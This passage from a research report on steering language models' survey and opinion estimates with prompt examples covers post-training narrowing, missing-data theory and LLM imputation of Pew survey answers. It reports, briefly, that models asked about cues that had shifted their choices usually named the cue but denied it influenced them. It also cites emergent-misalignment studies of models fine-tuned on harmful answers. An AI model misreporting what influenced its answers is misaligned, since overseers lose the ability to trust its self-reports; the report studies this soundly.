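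The researcher also has to test questions that the examples do not cover, preferably including some that the model answers too high and some that it answers too low. Suppose the model is 15 points too high on the policy and 10 points too low on another question. If the examples lower both answers by 12 points, the first error shrinks to 3 points and the second grows to 22, so the average error is still 12.5 points. A researcher who tested only the first question could mistake this general push toward "no" for a correction.

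Another check is to reverse the examples, since urban and rural answers should each move the output toward their own group's opinion. Blandfort and colleagues found that opposite cues often had unequal effects. In 44% of the rescue tests where a model started neutral between the groups, it was significantly easier to push one way than the other.

Movement toward a target is weak evidence by itself. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people endorsed a particular answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer more often than a right one (40.2% against 31.8%). On moral questions, the rates were almost equal (36.8% and 37.1%). This is not surprising, because the models' initial moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, as guessing would. But the results show that a model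 can move toward the intended answer without using any information about why it is right.

Asking the model what influenced it is not a reliable substitute for these controls. Blandfort and colleagues asked models about cases where cues had significantly moved their choices opposite to the intended direction. In 78% of these cases, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

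### Effects on unrelated questions

Examples can also change answers that nobody meant to correct. Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that narrow examples of bad conduct in a prompt can change a model's answers in unrelated domains, an effect called spillover.

Researchers have studied spillover more closely in fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice or insecure computer code. They then scored the models' answers to 822 other prompts for malice. Answers tended to be more malicious when the original model represented the new prompt as closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between this distance and malice was −0.73.

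If that pattern held for prompt examples, a researcher could expect distant topics to be safer. But when Li and colleagues used prompts to make models adopt a malicious persona, they found no such decline with distance. If examples work like a persona, a model's answers on distant topics may change as much as its answers on related ones.

Ordinary reading can also change a model's answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models about issues such as gun control and abortion before and after the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, including *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. In tasks where each available action implied a political position, Grok 4 changed its action in 23.3% of cases and GPT-5 in 10.1%.

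Examples in a prompt come before the model answers, so they can change its answers to unrelated questions as well. A prompt that brings a model's answer on a tax closer to public opinion might also change its advice on medical treatment or on lying to a friend later in the same conversation. Earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers too, but weighting cannot, because it happens after the interview. Doubling a rural respondent's weight changes the estimate but none of the respondent's answers. To detect side effects from examples, a researcher needs a second set of test questions, on which the answers should stay the same, and has to compare any changes with the variation between identical runs.

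## How post-training weakens the effect of examples

Examples can correct a skewed answer only if the model changes its answer in response to them. A base model learns to do this because predicting the next word often depends on working out who is writing and what kind of text it is. Post-training instead rewards the model for answers that people prefer, and much of it treats one answer to each question as the best. Almost every model that companies offer to the public has been post-trained.

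### How rewards strengthen a prior

A common form of post-training maximises a reward while penalising distance from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

A higher β gives the reward more influence over the trained model. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(β × reward gap). Suppose a base model answers "approve" 50% of the time, and the reward for approving is higher by 0.2. After training, the model answers "approve" 73% of the time at β = 5 and 98% of the time at β = 20.

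Adding examples that lower the base model's figure from 50% to 20% divides its odds by four. If the reward does not depend on what the examples contain, the same examples also divide the trained model's odds by four, but at β = 20 this lowers its figure only from 98% to 93%.

A reward that depended on the group in the prompt could prevent this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, which score answers during post-training, on questions from American opinion surveys. Each prompt named a demographic group through a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the trait with the group's answer. None of these methods made much difference to how well the rewards matched the group's opinions. The effect sizes were 0.064 to 0.148, where 0.1 usually counts as small, and most of the models matched the groups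 better without such a prompt.

Most of the data date from 2024, and the prompts contained no examples of the groups' opinions. Elle also didn't train any language models with these rewards. Still, a reward model that scores the same answer highest for every group would train a language model to give that answer regardless of the group.

Narrowing can also build up over several stages of training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured the share of probability that would have to move to a different answer for OLMo-2's answers to match a target distribution. This share was 24% for the base model, 32% after training on sample answers, 41% after training on preferences and 44% after reinforcement learning.

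### Two uses of examples

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish examples that bring out a skill from examples that should change the answer distribution. A few labelled film reviews show a model which task to perform, and it may already be able to do that task. One person's survey answers give the model information it could not have had, so it has to move away from its prior. Correcting a moral or political answer requires this second kind of response, which they call in-context steerability.

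They built more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, individual annotators' ratings of hate speech and random draws of numbers. They used these tasks to compare the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the post-trained models with three prompt formats and counted only the best result. For comparison, they also used eight ordinary benchmarks on subjects such as science and reading comprehension.

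| Comparison | Post-trained worse | No clear difference | Post-trained better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks, accuracy | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering tasks with free-text answers, loss | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary benchmarks, accuracy | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The paper gives totals of 76 and 24 for the accuracy comparisons, each one more than the sum of the counts in its row. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real answer, so a lower loss is better. Two of the seven improvements in the first row were in predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches.

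In the task closest to a survey prompt, the models were given up to 21 of a person's World Values Survey answers and predicted the next one. The table converts the loss into the typical probability a model assigned to the person's real answer. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy: base → post-trained | Probability of the real answer | Calibration error (points) |
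|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 22% → 1.7% | 1.5 → 22.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 18% → 1.3% | 2.0 → 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 21% → 17% | 1.2 → 2.4 |

Accuracy fell only slightly. The larger change, at least in Gemma and Qwen, was that the models became overconfident. They put nearly all their probability on one answer, and were wrong more often than not. This would distort any estimate that averages probabilities over respondents. An overconfident model could still change its answer whenever the examples changed, so the loss figures probably overstate how much steerability the models lost. The main results also average over prompts of different lengths, which hides how much each version gained from each additional example.

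Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: priors too strong for examples to override, too much training on tasks with one correct answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They leave it to later research to determine which of these are responsible.

### Training a model to follow its examples

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and replaces the usual post-training:

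1. Take a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and write a short description of it.
2. Put the examples in random order after the description. In a fifth of cases, leave the description out.
3. Train the model to predict each answer from everything before it, without training it to predict the description or the questions.
4. Go through the training data once, about 38,800 sequences in all.

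At the first answer, the model has little information about the person, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. At later answers, it does best by learning from the examples. The shuffling also trains it to ignore order.

On tasks from sources outside the training data, models tuned with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy improved in three, worsened in two and did not clearly change in ten. The method therefore mostly preserves the base model's steerability and improves its probabilities. It also helped when the prompt contained no examples. On questions about opinion in different countries, Gemma's divergence from the real answers was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the post-trained model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning, where 0 is a perfect match.

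The tuned models are much worse assistants. On an instruction-following test, the tuned Gemma scored 41% and the ordinary post-trained version scored 81%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already gone through ordinary post-training, the average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard tuned models, so post-training had not permanently removed the ability to use examples. In another test, they trained base models on 3,900 sequences of tasks with correct answers, in the same format. The loss was 1.03, the same as with an equal amount of the steering data and lower than the base models' 1.19. A limited amount of training on single correct answers doesn't seem to weaken the effect of examples, provided that the training prompts contain several examples.

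### A narrower default and a weaker response

A model can favour one view without being hard to steer. For example, it might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch as soon as a user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean a strong tendency toward one view, and "steerability loss" to mean a reduced ability to adopt another view on request. They measured both while training models toward one side of a disagreement.

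They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each side of six values, then tested it on new questions. To steer a model, they described a value in words and told the model to follow it, so the prompts contained no examples. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

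| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Stronger training toward one side reduced steerability more. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest.

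Disagreement in the training data did little to preserve the minority view. In one test with Llama, the preference labels favoured one side on 75% of the training questions and the other side on the rest. At the strongest pressure, the model chose the majority side on 93% of new questions, about the same as when every label favoured it (92%). With a 55–45 split, it chose the majority side on 70%. Recruiting representative annotators would therefore not be enough to make the model reflect their views in proportion.

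The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge rated Llama's answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When the instructions asked for the view opposed by training, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model still argued for that view, although it almost never chose it in the multiple-choice test.

The researchers link steerability to recognition, which they test by having the model read a description of one side and pick the action that matches it. Recognition declined along with steerability, and training only on recognition questions restored both while leaving the default mostly unchanged. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with that wording.

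Results from real survey questions complicate this explanation. The researchers also trained Llama toward the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans in Pew surveys. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognise the other view can't explain the decline. However, recognition training raised steerability to 66%, higher than before any training.

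The near-total loss in the table is an extreme case, because ordinary post-training has many goals and is rarely this one-sided. The steering prompts also contained no examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about how models respond to examples.

### Evidence that post-training helps

In the Swiss questionnaire study by Haller and colleagues, post-training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 54.5% to 83.9%. In the coin-flip experiments, two of the three post-trained models followed recent flips more closely than their base versions did. These results seem to conflict with those of Sorensen and colleagues, but differences in the type of task, the answer format or the strength of the prior could explain why.

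The type of task explains some of the difference. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on detecting illicit promotion, a task with right answers. With 32 examples, the post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all outperformed their base versions. In the *Spectrum Tuning* tests, post-training also raised the accuracy of all three models on a number game where they predicted a person's judgments. The largest gain was Llama's, from 62.5% to 67.5%.

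In both the Swiss questionnaire and the World Values Survey task, a model predicts a person's next answer from earlier ones. Post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 48.8% to 64.1% on the Swiss questions but lowered it from 41.6% to 39.4% on the World Values Survey. The models were the same in both tasks, so the questions or the prompts are a more likely cause of the difference.

Haller and colleagues presented the examples to every model as a chat between a user and an assistant, a format models learn in post-training, while the base models in the *Spectrum Tuning* tests got plain text. The Swiss prompts also had 60 yes-or-no answers from each politician, compared with at most 21 answers in the other test, often to questions with more than two options. The chat format may have put the base models given the Swiss prompts at a disadvantage, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

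Llama 70B's base version also used the examples when predicting Swiss politicians' views. It correctly predicted the views of 82.0% of politicians on redistribution and 77.4% on the environment, but only 26.5% on state security and 24.1% on the punishment of criminals. Opinion on the last two statements was nearly even, so a model that ignored the politicians' other answers would have been right about half the time. On those statements, the base model distinguished between politicians but often predicted the opposite of their views.

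Majority label bias could produce this pattern. If left-wing politicians answered "yes" to more of the 60 questions, a model that repeated the more common answer would predict that they agreed with everything, including harsher punishment. In that case, post-training improved how the model interpreted the examples, but didn't necessarily make it more responsive to them.

The improvement in accuracy also did not carry over to the population estimate. The 70B model's mean absolute bias barely changed, and the 8B model's rose from 12.8 to 28.7 points. Post-training made the 70B model's answers much more decisive, raising the standard deviation of its "yes" probabilities from 9 to 41 points. This helps predict individuals' answers, but a pollster needs an accurate average.

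The strength of the prior may explain the remaining differences. Post-training gives a model little reason to prefer heads to tails, but it may give the model firm views on moral and political questions. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how often models accept a belief in the prompt that contradicts the answer they would give without it. Base models usually accepted it at least as often as post-trained models did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its post-trained version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than its base version. GPT-5's small gain from seeing a country's real percentages would also fit a strong prior, although GPT-5 may already have learned that country's opinions.

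A better test would give both versions of a model the same survey questions and examples in both formats. It would then sort the questions by how one-sided the model's answers are without examples. If the prior is responsible, post-training should reduce the effect of examples most on the questions with the most one-sided answers. If the format is responsible, the difference between the versions should change with the format.

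### Respondents the weights cannot reach

A prior acts like a set of imaginary respondents, much like the starting counts of heads and tails in the Bayesian rule that Gupta and colleagues tested. For opinions, let a be the imaginary approvals and b the imaginary disapprovals. After n examples, k of them approving, the estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The model's default is a / (a + b), and its prior carries as much weight as a + b examples. Default collapse changes a / (a + b), and steerability loss corresponds to an increase in a + b. Recognition training left Llama's default mostly in place but made the model easy to steer again, which corresponds to a decrease in a + b with little change in a / (a + b).

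Suppose half of a population approves of a policy, but a post-trained model initially estimates 90% approval, with a prior equivalent to 45 approving examples and 5 disapproving ones. If a researcher adds ten examples, five of them approving, the estimate only falls to (45 + 5) / (50 + 10), or 83%, even though the added examples match the population's approval rate.

| Approvals among the ten examples | Estimate |
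|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 92% |

No choice of ten examples can bring the estimate below 75%. In survey terms, the prior is like 50 unrepresentative respondents in a sample of 60. A pollster could reduce their weights or leave them out, but a researcher using a prompt can only choose the other ten. Getting within 5 points of the true figure would take 350 balanced examples. If the prior were worth only five examples, ten balanced ones would bring the estimate down to 63%.

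In real models, the prior may not have a fixed weight, since discounting older evidence also weakens it. A researcher can check this by lengthening the prompt while keeping it balanced. If the prior stays worth 50 examples, the estimate should fall from 83% with ten examples to 79% with 20 and 72% with 40. If it falls much faster, the prior is weakening. If it stays at 83%, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

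## Filling in missing survey answers

Even when a model follows its examples closely, its output depends on who supplied the answers in them. Most surveys have gaps because some people never reply and others skip questions. The reason answers are missing determines whether balanced examples can make up for these gaps.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of an online textbook, explains three categories that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976:

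- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** Every answer has the same chance of being missing, as when a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the interviews. The remaining answers are a smaller but fair sample.
- **Missing at random (MAR).** The chance differs between groups that the researcher can observe, but is the same for everyone within a group. For example, rural people may reply less often than urban people, whatever their opinions.
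- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** The chance still varies within the observed groups, for reasons the researcher doesn't know. It may depend on the missing answer itself, as when people with weaker opinions reply less often.

Post-stratification can handle the first two, in which selection is ignorable. The third is non-ignorable selection, and correct weights do not fix it.

### When opponents reply less often

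Suppose the true approval rates are those in the earlier survey example, 70% among urban people and 40% among rural people, so 55% of the population approves. Suppose also that urban people reply at the same rate whatever their view, but 10% of rural supporters reply and 5% of rural opponents do.

Out of every 100 rural people, 40 are supporters and 60 are opponents, so the pollster hears from four supporters and three opponents. Approval among rural respondents is 4/7, or 57%, instead of 40%. With the correct population shares, the estimate is

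0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 57% = 64%

This is 9 points too high, although the weighted sample has exactly the right proportion of rural people.

Polling more people in the same way would not help. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, uses a general formula for the error of a sample mean:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between replying and approving, N is the size of the population, n is the number of replies, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. With 100,000 rural people and 7,000 replies, the error is 0.096 × 3.65 × 0.49, or 17 percentage points. The error is large even though the correlation is below 0.1, because the low response rate multiplies the correlation by 3.65. With a million people and 70,000 replies, the error would be the same. Bailey notes that nonresponse often exceeds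 90% even in polls that contact people at random.

A prompt built from these replies has the same error. If a researcher picks ten urban and ten rural answers, about seven of the urban ones and six of the rural ones will be approvals, for a total of 13 in 20, or 65%. A representative prompt would have 11. Splitting rural respondents into narrower groups, such as age groups, helps only if the grouping explains why opponents don't answer.

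Giving each rural opponent twice the weight of a rural supporter would restore the correct 40%. But you can't tell from the survey data alone that opponents reply half as often as supporters.

Bailey estimated the size of this problem in a 2019 survey of American adults. A model that allowed for non-ignorable selection put support for Donald Trump in the Midwest 10 points higher than ordinary weighting did. In its estimates, Democrats were also more racially conservative and Republicans less supportive of tax cuts, so the parties disagreed less. If the model is right, a prompt with the correct numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still exaggerate how far apart they are.

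The model relies on a randomised response instrument, something that changes people's willingness to reply without changing their opinions. In Wisconsin in 2022, for example, pollsters offered $30 to a random group of adults. Suppose that 40% of rural supporters and 20% of rural opponents reply without payment, and that payment raises these rates to 80% and 60%. Approval among respondents then falls from 57% to 47%. Because the payment was offered at random, the drop suggests that the unpaid sample had too few opponents, and a statistical model can use the size of the drop to estimate how many are missing.

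The correction works only if the payment has the same effect on both sides. In the example, it multiplies everyone's odds of replying by six. A payment that appealed mainly to opponents could make the corrected estimate worse than the ordinary one. Bailey therefore recommends reporting the assumptions behind both estimates when they differ. A researcher collecting new answers for a prompt could run the same experiment, but it is too late to do that with a finished survey.

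### Multiple imputation

When people skip a question, a researcher can fill in the missing answers with estimates, which is called imputation. Filling each gap once would treat guesses as if they were real answers. Multiple imputation instead creates several completed datasets with different plausible answers, analyses each one, and averages the results. The variance of the average is

T = U + (1 + 1/m) × B

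where U is the average variance within the datasets, B is the variance between their estimates, and m is the number of datasets. Suppose five datasets each give a standard error of 0.05, so U is 0.0025, and B is 0.001. T is then 0.0037, which raises the standard error to 0.061.

A language model could supply the plausible answers, but it may repeat the same answer too often. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, factual questions ten times each while removing more and more of the passage that contained the answer. On questions where the passage mattered most, accuracy fell to 5% without it, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the replies on average. On 41 of 400 questions, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer without the passage. In a survey, five identical wrong answers would make B zero and hide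 the uncertainty.

### A test on Pew surveys

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, compared language models with statistical imputation. Their main test used 140 opinion questions from 14 waves of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, on subjects such as guns, race and economic inequality. For each question, they followed these steps:

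1. Draw 500 people who answered the question and gave their demographic details.
2. Delete half of the answers to the question. The deletions are completely random, depend on people's political ideology, or depend on the answer itself.
3. For each gap, show the model the person's characteristics, along with those of 10 or 100 other respondents and their answers to the same question. Ask for the probability of each answer.
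4. Use these probabilities to create five completed datasets.
5. Estimate how strongly the opinion is related to political ideology, using the slope of a regression line.

The task suits a language model better than most of the prompts discussed so far, because the examples answer the question of interest. The researchers also know the deleted answers, so they can measure the error.

The two main measures were absolute error and coverage. Absolute error is the distance between the estimated slope and the true one. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true slope, so it should be about 95%. *How to evaluate imputation methods* treats coverage below 90% as a sign of poor quality.

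The standard method in the comparison was predictive mean matching. It uses a regression to find the five respondents whose predicted answers are closest to the prediction for the person with the missing answer, then copies one of their real answers at random. The table compares this method with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and with leaving out everyone whose answer is missing. Each cell gives the median absolute error, then the coverage.

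| Why answers were missing | People with gaps left out | Predictive mean matching | gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 0.040, 95.7% | 0.038, 95.7% | 0.035, 90.0% |
| Depended on ideology (MAR) | 0.046, 91.4% | 0.047, 95.4% | 0.044, 88.2% |
| Depended on the answer (MNAR) | 0.062, 88.6% | 0.052, 88.4% | 0.048, 87.5% |

The language model's errors were slightly smaller than those of predictive mean matching, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its confidence intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and missed the true slope more often. This difference in coverage was significant when which answers were missing depended on ideology. When it depended on the answer itself, coverage was below 90% for both methods.

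Examples did improve on zero-shot prompting, in which the model was given only the characteristics of the person whose answer was missing. Without examples, the coverage of gpt-oss-120b was about 76%, 65% and 78% in the three conditions. Adding examples reduced its error significantly only when the gaps depended on ideology, from 0.064 to 0.044. When the gaps depended on the answer, 100 examples reduced the error only from 0.049 to 0.048.

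With 100 examples, the language model, gpt-oss-120b, also took about 15 minutes per question on specialised processors, while the statistical methods took one to seven seconds, mostly on a laptop. Holtdirk and colleagues first published the study in June 2026. In their November revision, they recommend established multiple imputation as the better default.

### Similar respondents or a stratified set

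Before the main test, the researchers tried 84 ways of choosing and presenting the examples, using two Qwen models and ten questions from a separate Pew wave. They picked examples at random, by greatest or least similarity to the person whose answer was missing, or to cover many kinds of people. They also varied the number of examples, the prompt format and the similarity measure.

Some versions stratified the examples by answer option, using an equal number for each option regardless of how many respondents chose it. This ensures that every answer appears in the prompt, but it misrepresents how common each answer is. If 85% of respondents called an issue important on a question with two options, a stratified prompt with 100 examples would show only 50 who did.

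The researchers chose the most similar respondents, without stratifying them by answer, and a prompt that asked for probabilities. Prompt format mattered most for the larger Qwen model, and the effect of the selection method depended on the rest of the design. This first test used only ten questions, so the choice is weak evidence against stratifying by answer. None of the 84 versions balanced demographic groups, so the test provides no evidence against doing that.

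Unlike a balanced prompt, this method fills in each missing answer using examples from similar respondents, so a rural Republican and an urban Democrat get different prompts. Each group then counts in proportion to its numbers in the completed dataset, as the politicians did in the Swiss study. The method still assumes that people who didn't answer hold views like those of similar people who did, so it fails under non-ignorable selection for the same reason as weighting.

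The language model did more than repeat its examples' majority answer. Holtdirk and colleagues also filled each gap with the most common answer among the ten most similar respondents, without using a language model. When the gaps depended on ideology, this rule had an error of 0.089 and coverage of 51%, while gpt-oss-120b with ten examples had an error of 0.048 and coverage of 84%. Part of that gain probably came from varying the filled-in answers across five datasets, which the rule did not do.

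### A correct slope and a wrong share

The study measured the relation between an opinion and ideology, which can remain correct even when the share of people with each opinion is wrong. The similar results under non-ignorable selection therefore do not show that missing opponents do little harm.

Suppose 40% of the people surveyed support a policy. Supporters average 3 on an ideology scale and opponents average 2, so the slope of ideology on support is 1, the difference between the two averages. If half of the opponents don't answer, for reasons unrelated to ideology, the remaining opponents still average 2. The slope stays at 1, but apparent approval rises to 57%.

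Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) state in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR* that leaving out people with missing answers is valid if the missing variable is a predictor in the regression and its absence depends on its own value but not on the outcome. In Holtdirk and colleagues' regression, opinion is the predictor and ideology is the outcome, so this rule applies when answers go missing because of the answers themselves. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that leaving people out can give an unbiased slope in that case. The rule doesn't apply when the gaps depend on ideology, and *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* lists linear regression as generally biased when missingness depends on the outcome.

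The error from leaving out people with missing answers was largest when the chance of an answer being missing depended on the answer itself. Deleting mostly high or mostly low answers narrows the range of opinion, which makes the slope harder to estimate. The relation between opinion and ideology may also be curved, in which case the slope would depend on which answers remain.

A researcher who wants a model to reflect public opinion needs it to get the share of people giving each answer right. Holtdirk and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance between the filled-in and real answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. When the chance that an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, zero-shot prompting had the smallest distance of all the methods. Every method that learned from the observed answers reproduced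 their skew.

This is direct evidence that examples can pass on a selection error, because the model's general knowledge of American opinion gave a better overall distribution than respondents' answers did. But deleting half of the answers based on their content is a severe test, and a milder skew might do less damage than the model's own errors. Zero-shot prompting also had one of the lowest coverage rates, so it was a poor way to estimate the slope.

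### Prediction scores

A single score can be misleading. Across ten imputation methods, those with a smaller total variation distance also tended to have a smaller error in the slope when the gaps depended on ideology (a rank correlation of 0.90). When the gaps depended on the answer itself, the correlation was only 0.08.

Scores for predicting individual answers were also unreliable. A decision-tree method had the highest macro-F1, which averages F1 over the answer options, when gaps were completely random or depended on ideology, but its coverage was only 73% to 85% across the three conditions.

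One reason is that always giving the most likely answer raises accuracy but removes real variation. The researchers saw this when tuning TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. Filling every gap with the most likely answer gave 42% coverage and an error of 0.101, while drawing answers at random from the model's predicted probabilities gave 90% coverage and an error of 0.049. Researchers who judge prompt examples only by how many people's answers the model predicts correctly could therefore choose the wrong set.

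### Topics that examples did not correct

The language models' coverage also depended on the subject. Across the 14 waves, with 100 examples, it fell as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the lowest figures on race in America and on gender and leadership. The coverage of predictive mean matching never fell below 86%.

Holtdirk and colleagues examined two questions more closely by repeating the test 100 times with Qwen3-30B-A3B. One was about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business position, and they chose it from a group of questions on which the model did badly. When answers were missing completely at random, the estimated slope was too low by an average of 0.143 with ten examples, with coverage of 23%, and by 0.141 with 100 examples, with coverage of 19%. Predictive mean matching had an average error of −0.006 and coverage of 93%.

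The available answers were a fair sample in this condition, so selection can't explain the error. Using ten times as many examples made almost no difference, as one would expect from a prior that examples can't override. The confidence intervals were wide enough for the random variation in the estimates, so the low coverage came from a consistent error in one direction. More varied answers would address the problem that van Buuren found, but they would not have been enough here.

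The other question asked how often people come across altered or made-up videos and images. With 100 examples, the average error was −0.047 and coverage was 96%. Two questions are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast is a reason not to test a method on factual or everyday questions and then use it for contested ones.

The main test may also have favoured the language models, because its surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and the survey results could be in the models' training data. On two later Pew waves about American politics, from July 2024 and January 2025, both models fell further behind predictive mean matching. The opinions in those waves were more closely tied to ideology, so the cause could be the subject rather than the date. On a 2021 German election survey, which predates gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff, the model's coverage was 78%, compared with at least 96% for predictive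 mean matching.

### Testing assumptions about the missing people

When selection may be non-ignorable, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding more data on why answers are missing or running what-if analyses. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that language models may be more useful for proposing what-if scenarios than for filling in the answers. In the rural example, the pollster sees 57% approval and can calculate what actual approval would be under different assumptions about how often opponents reply.

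| Rural opponents' reply rate, relative to supporters' | Implied rural approval | Implied population approval |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 57% | 64% |
| Three-quarters | 50% | 60% |
| Half | 40% | 55% |
| One-third | 31% | 50% |

A researcher could build a prompt for each row, with six, five, four or three approvals among the ten rural examples, and compare the model's answers. If the answers range from 64% to 50%, the result depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the survey. If they barely change, the model is giving little weight to the rural examples, and a better survey would not fix that.

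## Where survey theory predicts failure

Non-ignorable selection is only one way a sample with the right share of every group can give a wrong answer. Survey statisticians have described several others, and most of them also apply to prompts.

### Errors about a group

Suppose a researcher prompts a model separately for each stratum and averages the outputs by population share. The model's answer for stratum s is the true mean plus an error:

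mₛ = μₛ + eₛ

The weighted estimate is then

Σ Pₛ mₛ = Σ Pₛ μₛ + Σ Pₛ eₛ

The first sum on the right is the correct answer. The second is a weighted sum of errors, which remains even when every Pₛ is exactly right. It is zero only if the errors cancel.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, apply this reasoning to companies that simulate their customers. They distinguish a "wrong WHO", a sample with the wrong mix of people, from a "wrong WHAT", in which the model gives the wrong answers for those people. With Sₛ as the stratum's share of the simulated sample, their decomposition becomes

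true average − simulated average = Σ (Pₛ − Sₛ) μₛ − Σ Sₛ eₛ

In the earlier survey example, the true approval rates are 70% for urban people and 40% for rural people. Suppose a model gives 75% and 60%, and 80% of the simulated people are urban. The unweighted estimate is 72%, 17 points above the true 55%. Nine of those points come from the wrong mix of people and eight from the wrong answers.

Reweighting to equal shares lowers the estimate only to 67.5%. It removes the nine points of error caused by unequal shares, but the error from wrong answers grows from 8 points to 12.5 because rural people, whom the model describes worst, now count for more. Reweighting can even make the estimate worse. If the model gave the correct 70% for urban people but 80% for rural people, equal shares would raise the estimate from 72% to 75%.

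The Swiss questionnaire is the clearest test of this problem, because the largest model was 19.8 points off on state security despite a perfect sample. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a similar result. The research company Prolific simulated 996 people, and their answers had roughly three times the error of a single guess the model made without any information about them. Asking for each person's answer probabilities instead of one forced answer cut the error by 35% to 48%, but post-stratification did not reduce the remaining error.

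### Correcting the output

To remove such an error, a researcher has to compare the model's answers with real ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, do this with a small survey and a large file, such as census records, that contains people's characteristics but not their opinions:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f(X) is the model's prediction for someone with characteristics X. The first sum averages the predictions for the N people in the large file. The second averages the real answer Y minus the prediction across the n survey respondents. If the model predicts 67.5% approval for the population and is 12.5 points too high for the respondents, the estimate is 55%. This correction removes the model's bias if the respondents represent the population or survey weights make up for any imbalance.

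The human answers do most of the work in this method. When the file is much larger than the survey, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.10, a survey of 1,000 people is as precise as one of 1,111. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two American surveys. Predictors trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions.

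*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds a factor λ that multiplies every prediction in the formula. A researcher can lower λ to limit the influence of a poor model, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the plain survey average.

A correction that is right for the whole population can be wrong for groups within it. In the example, the model is 5 points too high for urban people and 20 points too high for rural people. Subtracting 12.5 points from both leaves the urban figure 7.5 points too low and the rural figure 7.5 points too high, so the urban error has grown. Tigre and Souto cite a case from *Valid Survey Simulations* in which a population-wide correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

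This method also needs human answers to the question of interest. Supervised calibration needs them only for other questions, so it competes directly with placing those questions in a prompt. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, use these steps:

1. Obtain the model's estimate of how a group answers some questions with known survey results.
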